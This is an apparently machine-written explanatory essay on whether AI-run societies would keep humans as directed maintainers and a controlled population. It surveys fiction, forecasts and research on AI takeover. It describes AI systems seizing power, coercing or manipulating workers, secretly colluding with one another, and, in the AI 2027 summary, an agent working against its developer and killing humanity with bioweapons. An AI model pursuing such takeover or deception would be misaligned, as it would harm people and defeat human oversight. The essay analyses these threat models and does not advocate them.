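# Whether a society run by AI would keep humans as skilled maintainers and a controlled population

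## What the scenario claims and where it comes from

Artificial intelligence (AI) may come to run most of an economy and a government before machines can do all the physical work AI depends on. Some writers have imagined the society that could result, called here the managed-role scenario. AI systems, or a few people who own and command them, make the decisions. A minority of people, the maintainers, work under direction, repairing power lines, servicing chip factories and doing whatever else robots cannot. Everyone else belongs to a subordinate population. These people are alive and probably fed, but nobody needs their work and they have no say in government. Few people forecast the whole scenario, but its parts appear separately in arguments about robots and about political power, and in much fiction.

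### Four claims

The scenario holds only if four things are true together:

1. AI makes the main decisions about production and government.
2. AI still needs some human work, most of it physical.
3. The people who do that work cannot use the need as leverage, whether by striking, bargaining or leaving.
4. Whoever is in control keeps the other people alive and controlled, instead of supporting them as citizens, abandoning them or killing them.

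Any of these claims can be true while another is false. An AI with a robot for every job would make all the decisions and have no human maintainers. Electricians who won concessions by threatening to black out a data centre would be maintainers with real power. Rulers might coerce their mechanics and either let the rest of the population starve or support it with a decent pension.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise insist that each step in a pathway to AI catastrophe needs its own evidence, and that support for one step does not carry over to the whole. The probability of the scenario is the probability of the first claim, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. If, for illustration, every step had an even chance, the whole scenario would have a probability of about 6 per cent. Evidence for one step can also count against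 another. For example, evidence that AI will badly need human workers makes the second claim more likely but, on the face of it, the third less likely.

### Who rules

The claim that AI makes the main decisions could mean that AI systems rule for themselves or that a small group of people rules through them. An early statement of both versions appears in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy quoted at length a passage he had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The passage was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people. Joy called the bombings murderous and criminally insane, but admitted that he saw some merit in the passage's reasoning.

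Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people, and considers two cases. In the first, people let the machines decide. They accept machine decisions because the results are better, without handing over power in a single act or having it seized. Eventually the systems become too complex for anyone to manage without the machines, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. Kaczynski declines to guess how the machines would treat people. In the second case, a tiny elite keeps control of the large systems, and the mass of people becomes a useless burden to it. A ruthless elite might exterminate them. A humane one might use propaganda or biological techniques to lower the birth rate until they died out. A soft-hearted one might look after them, with hobbies for the bored and "treatment" for the dissatisfied, reducing them to the status of domestic animals.

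Of the futures Kaczynski describes, only the one with a soft-hearted elite resembles the managed-role scenario, but it has a subordinate population and no human maintainers, because he assumes that machines do all the work.

The two versions also call for different evidence. A human elite has familiar motives, and the history of past elites is relevant to how it might behave. Human history is a much weaker guide to how ruling AI systems would behave. A human elite would also have to keep the AI obedient, a problem ruling AI systems would not have. Ruling AI systems would need workers only to keep the hardware running, while a human elite would also need food, medicine and protection. If machines could meet all of these needs, the elite could do without other people's work.

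### AGI, self-sufficient AI and disempowerment

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, though usage varies. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, compared two definitions. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while Wikipedia's definition covers virtually all cognitive tasks. The difference matters for maintainers because mending an electrical transformer is economically valuable but only partly cognitive. An AI that meets the cognitive definition might be able to design a power station but not do the physical work of repairing it.

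Cotra finds the term too vague to be very useful and proposes another milestone, self-sufficient AI. She means a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that sustain them, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. To stay on, the AIs would have to maintain and eventually replace their power supply and the buildings that house their chips. To multiply, they would at some point have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch those into chips and build new power sources for them. The milestone depends on deployment as well as ability, so an AI that could run a power station through robots does not count if people are still running the power stations.

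Cotra's forecast that this will more likely than not happen within ten years is contested. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation with Cotra published later in 2026, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, puts his median at 50 years.

Once AI is self-sufficient, whenever that happens, it no longer needs human maintainers. Before then, AI systems that killed everyone would also destroy themselves. Cotra thinks AI could plausibly take over the world and hold it securely while still depending on people for key physical tasks. She also says AI systems might become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they lack. The managed-role scenario's maintainers belong to the period between takeover and self-sufficiency, which may be long, short or not occur at all.

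Disempowerment is the loss of people's ability to influence the economy, the state and their own future. Sienicki and Sienicki define a permanent form of it, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic way to regain it. They distinguish it from extinction and from irreversible civilisational collapse, in which people may survive but can no longer preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation. People could be permanently disempowered and still survive, or even prosper materially. This can also happen gradually, without a disaster or a revolt by machines.

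The managed-role scenario requires that people can no longer replace the machines that make decisions for them or reverse those decisions. A government that lets software manage the electricity grid, but can still replace the software and reverse its decisions, has delegated a task without being disempowered. People in the scenario need not be poor, so income figures alone would not be enough to tell whether it had come about.

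### Why cognitive skill does not bring physical skill

The claim that AI will still need human work rests largely on Moravec's paradox. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec remarked that computers reach adult level at intelligence tests or draughts fairly easily, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old is difficult or impossible. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) compares two tasks. People struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but can easily draw a box around each cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but did not match people at locating the cats until the 2010s.

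The gap is wider still for physical work, since a robot has to act on the world as well as perceive it. For a robot playing a grandmaster on a real chessboard, choosing the winning move is easier than picking up the piece. The robotics company Physical Intelligence has taken up the "Robot Olympics", a list of challenge tasks proposed by the roboticist Benjie Holson. The tasks include putting a key in a lock, washing a greasy pan and turning socks inside out.

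A system can learn to write or calculate from text, but text records very little of what a hand does. To pick up an egg, a robot needs sensors that register pressure, fingers that can adjust their grip in fractions of a second, and training on what happens when the egg slips. Making a language model larger doesn't provide the sensors or fingers. In the discussion between Cotra and Lee, Lee adds that a human body can work for decades and heals its own small injuries, whereas a prototype robot may need repair after a few days.

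A common explanation for Moravec's paradox is that evolution had many millions of years to refine movement and sight but hardly any time for algebra. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* disputes both this explanation and the pattern itself, arguing that nobody has tested the paradox empirically and that it may reflect only which problems AI researchers found interesting. Computer vision was long considered one of the hard problems, until deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on large quantities of data) brought rapid progress from about 2012. So although the paradox is a fair description of how AI developed, it is a poor basis for predicting how long robots will stay clumsy.

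In January 2026 Cotra judged that AI agents were better than human experts at one-shot tasks but worse than people at learning on the job and at long, open-ended projects. Newer models may already have made that judgement out of date. Cotra and Lee agree that manufacturers are producing humanoid robots, and Cotra estimates the number in the thousands or tens of thousands. The robots can walk and pick up objects, but Cotra grants that they are "not very useful right now". She suspects that the main obstacle is their control software, while Lee thinks that their bodies fall short as well.

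### Butler, Vonnegut and Brain

The idea of people as attendants of machines is much older than the computer. Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, described it in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that The Press of Christchurch printed on 13 June 1863 under the name Cellarius. Butler applied the theory of evolution to machinery and concluded that people were creating their own successors. He predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and would probably live more comfortably as a result. He thought the change had begun, since "more men are daily bound down as slaves to tend" machines. Yet he expected machines to treat people kindly, because the machines would need people to feed and repair them and, above all, to build new ones.

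Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) develops the idea in a treatise by one of its characters, who answers two objections. The first is that machines will always be servants, because a machine that stops being useful to people dies out. He replies that the servant becomes the master by steps too small to notice. The second is that machines have no reproductive system. He replies that red clover needs the bumblebee to reproduce, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system, and people might likewise be part of the reproductive system of machines. He adds that people also depend on machines, and would be extinct within six weeks if they lost every machine and the knowledge of how to make one.

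Kurt Vonnegut's first novel, *Player Piano* (1952), divides an automated America into classes. In the city of Ilium, according to EBSCO's *Player Piano by Kurt Vonnegut*, an elite of manager-engineers lives on one side of the river, and the people whose jobs machines have taken live on the other with support from the state. A compulsory test sorts the population, and those who fail must join either the Army or a public works corps, according to LitCharts' *Player Piano*. The people with useful skills are privileged, and humans rule. But the managers and engineers are also losing their jobs, one by one, as technology advances, according to Splice Today's *A social satire in 1952*. A revolution against the system fails.

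The closest fictional match is Brain's *Manna*, from the early 2000s, in which software manages fast-food workers through headsets. It tells each worker where to walk and what to wipe, times every task, and says "lagging" to anyone who falls behind. Employers' systems share performance records, so a worker fired by one employer can hardly find a job with another. Wages stay at the legal minimum because an unemployed person is always ready to take the job.

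Once machines can see, robots replace the workers. The government houses the unemployed in windowless blocks on cheap land, two to a 5-by-10-foot room, and feeds them in shifts. The food is acceptable and the robots are polite, but they turn back anyone who walks too far, with excuses about construction work or a rabid dog, and drug those who persist. Cameras, microphones and robot police make a riot impossible. Elections continue, but only candidates with the support of the rich reach the ballot. *Manna* contains both a directed workforce and a captive population, but largely one after the other, whereas the managed-role scenario needs them at the same time.

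These stories help explain the scenario, but they are not evidence that it will happen, because a novelist decides whether the workers obey.

### Need and leverage

The managed-role scenario requires an AI economy that needs its human maintainers, but not so much that it would stop without them. If they could threaten to stop it, it is hard to see why they should accept having no say. An economy that could carry on without them would remove that threat, but then they would no longer be maintainers, only a population that nobody needs.

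*Manna* suggests one way that workers could be needed and still have little leverage. The restaurants need a workforce but can spare any particular worker, so no individual can bargain, and software that keeps colleagues apart makes it hard for them to act together. The passage in Joy and the treatise in *Erewhon* suggest another way. If the same machines supply everyone's food and water, a strike that shuts them down hurts the strikers first. Any remaining leverage might disappear over time, if the number of indispensable workers shrank gradually and each group lost its leverage before the next had reason to worry.

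How easily the human workers could be replaced depends on their skill, and Cotra and Lee discuss both extremes. Lee describes chip factories in Taiwan where thousands of people know things about particular machines that no textbook records, which makes them hard to replace. Cotra raises the possibility of people doing unskilled physical labour with cameras on their heads and earpieces through which an AI directs them. These workers would be far easier to replace because the AI would supply the knowledge. Lee accepts that a whole society could run this way a decade or more before robots could do everything cost-effectively, if people were willing, but he does not think they would put up with it.

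## The case that AI would keep human workers

Even a powerful AI that did not care about people would have a practical reason to keep them at work if it could not stay running without them. AI runs on chips that wear out, and making new ones takes mines, factories and a great deal of electricity. People still do much of the physical work this involves, and there are billions of them, with dexterous hands and bodies that heal. The AI could build machines to replace these people, but it would keep them as long as directing them took fewer resources and was safer.

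### "They will need us"

Samuel Butler made a version of this argument in his 1863 letter to The Press. He asked readers to imagine that every animal in Great Britain except humans died and that the country was cut off from the rest of the world. A great many people would die, and he argued that machines would be at least as badly off if people disappeared. Butler allowed that machines might one day reproduce without help, and that people had an interest in bringing this about, but he thought the day very remote. He still ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, people were already enslaved.

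In *Erewhon*, Butler gave the hopeful part of the argument to people he presented as complacent, who expect that the machines will "rule us with a rod of iron, but they will not eat us". The fictional writer of the novel's treatise on machines calls such a future dishonourable, and sees the danger in how readily people accept it.

A modern version is *You are Underestimating The Likelihood That Convergent Instrumental Subgoals Lead to Aligned AGI*, a forum post entered for a prize from the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund. Convergent instrumental subgoals are aims, such as staying in operation, that would help an AI achieve almost any other goal. Its author had supported the hardware in Google's data centres and concluded that even most people in technology underestimate how often computers fail and how much it takes to repair them. The post argues that an AI that suddenly killed everyone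 would destroy the supply chains for its own spare parts. Replacing people would take a long time and might not make economic sense, since they repair and copy themselves and are made of some of the most abundant materials in the universe. For these reasons, the post puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070, at 5 per cent, compared with the Fund's 15.

The post also proposes checking the argument by looking at how often data centres, long-distance optical networks and power stations need human intervention. If they need it often, an AI would take a large risk by getting rid of people. A fully automated data centre that did not rely on a global supply chain would be a warning sign.

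Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, told the author that an earlier version of the argument counted against suddenly killing people, but not against gradually automating them away. The author agreed that gradual automation might well happen. The argument also doesn't support the word "aligned" in the title. An AI that needs people to replace its failed drives has a reason to keep them alive and fit for work, but not to give them a say in anything. One commenter on the post expected an AI to keep people in a "prison/zoo" with no real power.

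### Poles, crawl spaces and mines

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*, a forum post on automating physical production, lists some of the physical work behind a chip: refining silicon, making machine tools and dies, producing materials for robot parts, generating energy, and building roads and bridges. In the discussion with Cotra and Lee, interviewer Clara Collier doubted that anyone could separate the chips and energy that directly support AI from the rest of the economy. A company has an obvious incentive to automate a chip factory, but may have much less incentive to automate the many small suppliers earlier in the supply chain.

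Lee's examples are all jobs that require someone on site. People climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cable, and squeeze through crawl spaces to connect it. If AI needs a resource from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to deal with problems the machinery can't handle. Even if robots did 99 per cent of each job, the AI would still need people in all of these places to do the rest.

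Lee also thinks that robots can dance fairly easily but that their hands are far behind human ones in touch and precision. He suggests that machines made of steel and plastic might always be worse than hands at some tasks, just as no aeroplane can land on a branch like a bird, though he isn't sure of this. Collier says robots might make up for their weaker hands by combining a pressure sensor with infrared, in the way that self-driving cars compensate for cameras that are worse than eyes by adding lidar, which measures distance with lasers.

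Even good robots might not make people unnecessary, because the cheapest way to do a job often uses both. Lee describes a robot, bolted to a factory floor, that does 90 per cent of a task. A humanoid robot could do the rest, but it is cheaper to have a person carry over the box of parts. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job, hire someone for what remains, and then expand the whole system. If so, employment would not have to fall as the number of robots grew.

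The price of a robot alone would not protect these jobs. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* gives the example of a $30,000 robot that replaces $30-an-hour labor around the clock and pays for itself in about six weeks. This assumes that the robot can do the job and keeps working. If it wore out after a week, it would have saved only about $5,000 in wages. The argument for keeping people is therefore much stronger where robots are clumsy or break down often than where they are merely expensive.

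### Cameras and earpieces

If AI learns to plan and diagnose before robots learn to handle things, the obvious solution is to have people do the manual work under AI's direction, as in the arrangement of cameras and earpieces that Cotra raised with Lee. A worker might replace a pump without knowing what it does.

In Lee's version, one AI model would make all the high-level decisions for a whole society, and a group of people would follow its detailed instructions. He considered this only a theoretical possibility, which could arise a decade or more before fully capable robots, and he hoped that people would refuse. Cotra suggested that it would take thousands of people, while Lee thought it would take far more.

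The technology alone does not make anyone a servant. An electrician with an earpiece and a good salary, who can quit and who votes for the government that regulates the AI, has a strange job but has not lost any power. The managed-role scenario arises only if AI also controls the things that would let workers refuse. Cotra thinks this combination of control and dependence is plausible, but does not explain how the AIs would keep control, which a strike would test.

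A mild version of the arrangement already exists. *Manufacturing shopfloor evolves with onset of the connected worker*, an opinion article in the trade magazine The Engineer, describes devices with cameras and small displays at a factory in Jackson, Minnesota, owned by the farm machinery maker AGCO. The devices guide workers through particular tasks, and an inspector can bring up brief instructions with a tap or a spoken command, or call a specialist. They replace a manual that workers don't have time to fetch, but inspectors still use their own judgement.

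Spoken instructions also have limits. Someone told exactly where a weld should go can still make a bad one, because a steady hand takes practice. Instructions would work best for jobs that most adults already have the manual skill to do, and where the difficult part is knowing what to do next.

### AI-directed human labour

In *The Industrial Explosion*, a note from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) treat something very similar as the first stage of a much larger change. They expect a period of "AI-directed human labour", in which AI makes human manual workers far more productive, before the explosion itself can start. The explosion is a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories.

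This stage would come first because it requires progress only in thinking, which they expect AI to master before physical work. Documents and meeting notes already record how people do office jobs, while data on physical tasks is expensive to collect. A company that has trained a powerful AI can also run millions of copies immediately, but a company that had designed a perfect humanoid robot would need years to build millions of them. Until then, there would be plenty of AI for mental work but a shortage of physical labour.

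Workers would carry sensors, which could be as simple as phones with cameras and microphones. The AI could then advise each worker in real time, find ways to improve how a whole factory operates, and coordinate many people on a complicated project, changing the plan as it monitored the work.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that all this could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply three factors:

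- Better workers: about 2 times. Studies of differences within firms suggest that the very best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and AI might bring most people up to that level or beyond it.
- Better firms: about 3 times. Firms two standard deviations above average in productivity produce roughly 1.7 to 3.7 times as much as the average firm, and AI could improve everyone's planning and organisation.
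- More manual workers: about 2 times, as people whose cognitive work AI has taken over move into physical jobs.

The product is 12, which they round to about 10. Only the first two factors make each worker more productive, so output per worker would rise about sixfold.

The estimate depends on some generous assumptions. The figures measure how much workers and firms differ today, and assuming that nearly all of them could match the best goes far beyond that evidence. The two figures may also overlap, since some firms are productive partly because they employ good workers. The third factor is a guess. Davidson and Hadshar call the note rough and say they are less confident than usual in its conclusions. They also point out that AI could not quickly improve a firm's equipment without advanced robotics, and that the pace would depend on regulation and on how well people adapted.

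But the argument for keeping people would still hold if the gain were much smaller than tenfold. If AI direction only doubled a manual worker's output, that worker would become more useful just as office workers were losing their value. An AI or an owner who wanted more chips and power stations would have a good reason to recruit people, at least until the gains ran out. Davidson and Hadshar expect the gains to run out because people can only become so efficient, and they think further demand would then go into developing robots. Davidson and MacAskill describe the same order of stages in a podcast conversation, *When will AI transform the physical world?*

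Workers might not benefit much from being more useful. Davidson and Hadshar write in their footnotes that people might lose some of their freedom as they become more productive. Wages for physical work might rise, but they might not if many more people were looking for it. Wages might also become more equal, because people who all follow the AI's directions become easier to substitute for one another. Physical workers could therefore become more valuable as a group while each became easier to replace, much like the restaurant staff in *Manna*.

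### Willing servants

Gregory Stock, a biophysicist and philosopher, argues in *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from a 2026 book, that an AI would not have to force anyone to do this work. He imagines a not especially bright AI wondering how to turn people into its minions. It decides to convince them that the arrangement is their idea and that the AI is serving them. It would have them build power stations, memory and advanced chips, and dig up rare earth minerals, which is too messy a job for robots. To be safe, it would also have them carry their phones everywhere, install monitors and give AI control of their weapons.

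Stock argues that people already do all of this. They build server farms, mine rare earths and use AI to scan their communications, and many of the cleverest neglect their friends and families to make AI more capable. Countries spend trillions of dollars competing to do it faster. He asks why a superintelligence would want to get rid of servants who work so hard and cost so little. He also doubts that it would have much reason to fight people for the Earth, since machines do better in a cold vacuum than on a wet planet.

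The extract then describes how an AI might exterminate people anyway. It would spend a century making them dependent on it, and would switch itself off and let them starve only after robots had learned every human job. According to an editor's note, Stock does not believe in such doomsday scenarios but wants readers to consider whether they are plausible.

Stock's examples show that people will build AI's infrastructure without being forced to, but not that they would keep doing so under AI rule. Today's data-centre builders work for companies that pay them and hope to sell something to other people. The builders can resign, and a government can refuse planning permission. If AI took over those companies and governments, the work might feel the same for a while, but the workers' reasons for doing it and their ability to stop could change.

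### Caretakers

In the scenarios so far, the AI needs people for everyday work. *Living with AGI*, a forum essay by funnyfranco (2025), who also signs as "A. Nobody", considers an AGI that has machines for that work and keeps people in case the machines fail. funnyfranco assumes that the AGI pursues a single task as effectively as possible, and thinks people could realistically survive alongside it only as caretakers.

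Human workers would be most useful in a disaster. An event that disabled electronic systems might leave human brains relatively unharmed, and the survivors could restart the machines. One such event is a geomagnetic storm, a disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field, which Cotra lists among the dangers a self-sufficient AI might have to prepare for. People are also good at improvising, which complex repairs sometimes require. The post by the former Google data-centre worker argues more generally that no AI can predict a chaotic world far ahead, so it might want to keep a form of intelligence that is vulnerable to different things.

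The AGI would keep only a few caretakers, because a small population uses fewer resources, is easier to watch, and is less able to rebel. According to funnyfranco, it would also keep them happy, because contented people are safer than people who obey out of fear. Funnyfranco expects it to rely on comfort and upbringing, because altering people's genes or brains to make them obedient would have unpredictable effects. After a few generations, people would be too attached to what the AGI gave them to risk losing it, and might be unable to imagine another way of life. Funnyfranco compares this to a Garden of Eden without the forbidden fruit.

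The weak point in this plan is that the AGI would have to restrict reproduction to keep numbers low, and funnyfranco doubts that even a superintelligence could remove all resistance to that. The AGI might allow some people to have children as a reward, or it might decide that keeping people was not worth the risk.

Caretakers would also have to cope when the AGI stopped working, possibly without instructions or electricity. People brought up to be content and never to question or try anything would be bad at this, and if the AGI supplied their food and water, they would lose those too. To be a useful backup, people would need their own supplies, their own knowledge and some practice at making decisions, which are also what they would need to live without the AGI.

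funnyfranco does not defend the idea as a prediction. The essay concedes that an AGI could almost certainly build systems to do everything the caretakers would do, and often do it better. Its author expects AGI to wipe people out, describes the essay as an attempt to reason from a premise they do not accept, and agrees with any reader who finds it "a little weak".

### Who would be worth keeping

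According to these arguments, AI would keep people as cheap labour, for the rare skills that a few of them have, or as insurance against a disaster.

Cheap labour would support a large workforce. If an AI can supply the knowledge through an earpiece, almost any healthy adult can do the work, and more workers would let the AI build more. Davidson and Hadshar expect many people to do physical work in this period because their cognitive work would no longer be useful. This fits badly with the managed-role scenario, in which most people have no useful work. While AI-directed labour was in demand, those without useful work would mainly be people too young, too old or too ill to do it.

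If AI depended on rare human skills, it would have a reason to keep a skilled minority, as the scenario requires. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to get the chip factories running again. An AI without their knowledge would need those particular people and could not replace them with untrained workers. But it would also have a strong incentive to learn what they know. Cotra expects that companies will train AI on this kind of knowledge because it is profitable, or that AI will become good enough at experimenting to work it out for itself.

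Insurance would justify keeping the fewest people, perhaps in a few settlements far enough apart that one disaster would not destroy them all. These people would have broad practical skills that they might never have to use. They would be useful even if robots were as dexterous as people, so this reason could in principle outlast the other two, but only until the AI had a backup it trusted more.

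Whichever reason applied, the AI would have to keep more people than it directly used. Workers get old, and someone has to raise and teach their replacements. Someone would also have to grow food and treat the sick for as long as machines could not. An AI that needed human maintainers for several generations would therefore also need families, farms and hospitals, and many of the people in them would do no maintenance work.

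## The case that human workers would be needed only for a time

Many people who expect powerful AI doubt that it would need human workers for generations. They think it would need them only until machines could do all of the work better or more cheaply, after which it would get nothing in return for feeding and supervising them.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Ajeya Cotra measures how much a sector depends on people by how much its output would fall if they all stopped working in it. She writes in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that farming output would fall by 100 per cent, as it would have in the year 1000. Tractors and combine harvesters greatly increase what farmers can grow, but they need people to operate them.

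As its machines improve, a sector could pass three thresholds:

- Adequacy: removing the people cuts output by less than 100 per cent. The machines can barely manage alone, and the loss is still catastrophic.
- Parity: removing the AIs would do more damage than removing the people, who may still be better at many important tasks.
- Supremacy: removing the people increases output.

A sector can rely heavily on machines long before it reaches adequacy. Cotra guesses that farm yields would fall by well over 90 per cent without machinery. The losses from separately removing people and machines can add up to far more than 100 per cent, because each makes the other more productive. A highly automated power station might therefore still shut down without its few remaining staff.

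Computers have already reached supremacy in chess. Anyone who wanted to win the most games per dollar would use computers without human partners. A person paired with a computer can still draw against another computer by always playing their partner's move, but Cotra calls the human in such a team "pure deadweight".

The sector that matters for the managed-role scenario is the AI production stack, which is everything that makes and runs AI, from mines and chip factories to power plants. Adequacy in this sector is roughly the point at which AI becomes self-sufficient. It could then survive without people, but it would lose so much output that it would still have a strong reason to keep them. That reason disappears at supremacy, when people's work is no longer worth the food they need or the trouble of dealing with them.

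A managed human workforce makes economic sense only below supremacy, even if the workers are unpaid. For illustration, if a worker adds $100 a day to output and costs $60 a day to feed, house and supervise, an AI that pays no wages gains $40 a day. If better machines reduce the worker's contribution to $50, the AI loses $10 a day and can't make up the loss by cutting wages. Many workers could become unnecessary well before supremacy, because that threshold compares the whole workforce with no workforce at all. If a few people did nearly all the useful work, the AI could dispense with the rest.

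The thresholds also affect how much power the workers have. Before adequacy, a strike by all the workers would eventually shut the AI down, but between adequacy and supremacy, the same strike would only leave it with fewer resources. The second period comes closest to what the managed-role scenario requires.

Cotra expects human workers to be needed only for a short time. She thinks AI will reach supremacy in AI research first, and that the resulting systems will learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. Production would then depend mainly on deploying AI widely enough and building enough robots. Lee expects people and robots to keep working together for much longer.

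### Almost never the most efficient solution

*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues more generally that humans are almost never the most efficient way to get what an AI wants. It responds to the hope that an AI that valued truth or beauty would keep humans because they produce both. Its example is an AI that values symmetry. Human bodies are fairly symmetrical, and people make many symmetrical things, such as car wheels. But the AI could use the same atoms to make things that are more symmetrical, or to build factories that produce symmetrical objects more efficiently. Yudkowsky and Soares find the same mistake in the film *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in pods to generate heat and electricity, although there are better ways to generate both.

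Yudkowsky and Soares then suppose that the AI's idea of symmetry does require human beings. It would still have no reason to keep the people now alive, since it could clone the most symmetrical person or engineer better ones. Nor would it have a reason to let people roam freely if farming them took fewer resources. Chickens are still the most efficient source of eggs, so people keep them in factory farms and breed them to lay faster. Some modern meat chickens have breasts so large that the birds cannot walk. Cattle farmers do not let their animals choose their mates. If companies learn to make beef without cows, Yudkowsky and Soares expect there to be far fewer cows.

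In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, on the same website, Yudkowsky and Soares apply the argument to work. They write that people would only slow down a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) as it built a power plant or designed an experiment. They point to chess, and to studies of medical diagnosis in which doctors using AI often do worse than the AI alone. Some people reply that human advice would still add a different point of view. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence could design AI minds that differed from one another far more than people do and used less energy.

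Both of their examples of people getting in the way involve thinking, so they are weak evidence about manual work. An AI that diagnoses better than a doctor may still need someone to take the blood sample. They also describe what a superintelligence could eventually do, without giving a date. Until it has designed and built a better worker, the most efficient way to replace a cable may be to send an electrician.

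The farming comparison fits the managed-role scenario quite well while people are still useful. It implies that an AI with no concern for its workers would feed and house them only as well as the work required, and would control who had children if that improved the workforce. It also implies that the AI would get rid of them once it had a substitute for their labor, the equivalent of synthetic beef.

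### Ruling people and replacing them

An AI that could subjugate humanity could probably also build something better than a human worker. It would be odd if it could outwit every government and army but couldn't build robots that did as much work per unit of energy as people, counting the energy used to grow their food.

Being able to dominate a creature does not mean being able to replace it. People controlled horses for thousands of years before anyone could build an engine to do their work, and farmers have nearly complete power over chickens but still cannot produce eggs without them. Once a substitute exists, however, it can have a large effect. Soares notes in *But why would the AI kill us?* that the horse population fell dramatically after the car was invented.

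An AI could take power largely by thinking and communicating. It might persuade officials, break into computer systems, make money and set its rivals against one another, while people did the physical work. To replace those people it would need a huge number of robots, which factories would still have to build, as Denain and Rivière point out in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026). An AI could therefore rule people for some time before it could replace them.

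Once in power, though, the AI could use the world's factories and laboratories to develop replacements for human workers, which might not be robots in the usual sense. In the conversation with Cotra and Lee, Cotra suggests that a superintelligent system might direct people and robots in laboratory research until they produced tiny, partly biological machines that copied themselves and made human labor unnecessary. Lee thinks that enough smart AI would probably find a solution like this, but that it might take decades.

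The AI might also get rid of people before machines were better than them at everything. Soares argues that a humanity that had built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing people would be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent this. Once machines could do the work adequately, even if people were still better at some of it, an AI could decide that being safe from people was worth a large loss of output.

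The objection is therefore wrong about what an AI could do when it first took power, but it is a good reason to doubt that the arrangement would last. The AI could devote enormous resources to replacing its workers, and would have more reason to do so if they were likely to rebel.

### The race ending of AI 2027

AI 2027, a fictional scenario with AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo as lead author, describes one way this could happen. In its "race" ending, a committee overseeing OpenBrain, an American company, votes 6–4 to keep using an AI, Agent-4, despite signs that it is working against the company. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. By the end of 2027, Agent-5 is becoming a trusted adviser to much of the US government, and people have probably missed their last chance to keep control of their future. Mass production of robots begins only after that.

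In 2028 the United States and China create special economic zones in which AI plans production. People who have lost their jobs to AI move there for very high salaries and a share in the companies. Agent-5 uses smartphones and augmented-reality glasses to instruct them in every detail of building its factories, whose designs are generations ahead of existing ones. By the end of the year the factories produce a million robots a month.

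In 2029 people realise that they are obsolete. A few niche industries still sell goods to the robot economy, but everyone else either pretends to do a job or relaxes on a luxurious basic income. The American and Chinese AIs have secretly agreed to replace themselves with a joint successor that shares their aims. By 2030 its factories have filled the zones and much of the ocean, and are beginning to spread around the places where people live. In mid-2030 the AI decides that people are too much of an obstacle and kills almost all of them with biological weapons, then uses drones to kill the survivors. According to the scenario's summary, the AI releases the weapons ["once a sufficient number of robots have been built"].

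Like the maintainers in the managed-role scenario, the workers in *AI 2027* do physical work directed by an AI, but they are willing and well paid. Most people believe that the AI is on their side, so it does not need to coerce them. The workers also stop being useful within about a year. By the time there is a large population with no useful work and no real power, hardly any maintainers are left. The two groups therefore exist largely one after the other, as they do in *Manna*.

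After killing everyone, the AI keeps some bioengineered creatures that are to humans what corgis are to wolves. They sit in something like an office, reading reports of the AI's work and approving of them, which satisfies some of its drives. This closely matches the argument about symmetry, which is that an AI might want something people provide and still have no use for the people who exist.

The story's dates are already earlier than Kokotajlo's own forecast. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, his median estimate for the full automation of AI research and development is the end of 2028, by which time the workers in the story have already built a vast robot industry. A delay of a year or two would not change the order of events. But if capable robots took decades longer to develop than capable AI, people could spend their whole careers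 working under an AI's direction. The AI would then have to keep its workers willing or under control for much longer than Agent-5 does.

### After people stop being useful

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is less sure that people would die once they stopped being useful. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he assumes that AIs acting against their developers' intentions have seized effectively all power. He guesses that, in expectation, about half of the people then alive would die, with around a 25 per cent chance of human extinction. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

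He considers three causes of death:

- The takeover itself. Killing people might help the AIs to win or keep power, and failed attempts could also kill many. If industrial expansion did not cause extinction, he would expect this to kill about 25 per cent of people, with a 5 per cent chance of extinction.
- Industrial expansion. The AIs might boil the oceans or use up the biosphere. He puts the chance that this kills a large share of people at about 25 per cent, including a 15 per cent chance of extinction.
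- A wish to kill people, or to alter them so much that it amounts to killing them. He thinks this unlikely, with an 8 per cent chance of many deaths and a 4 per cent chance of extinction.

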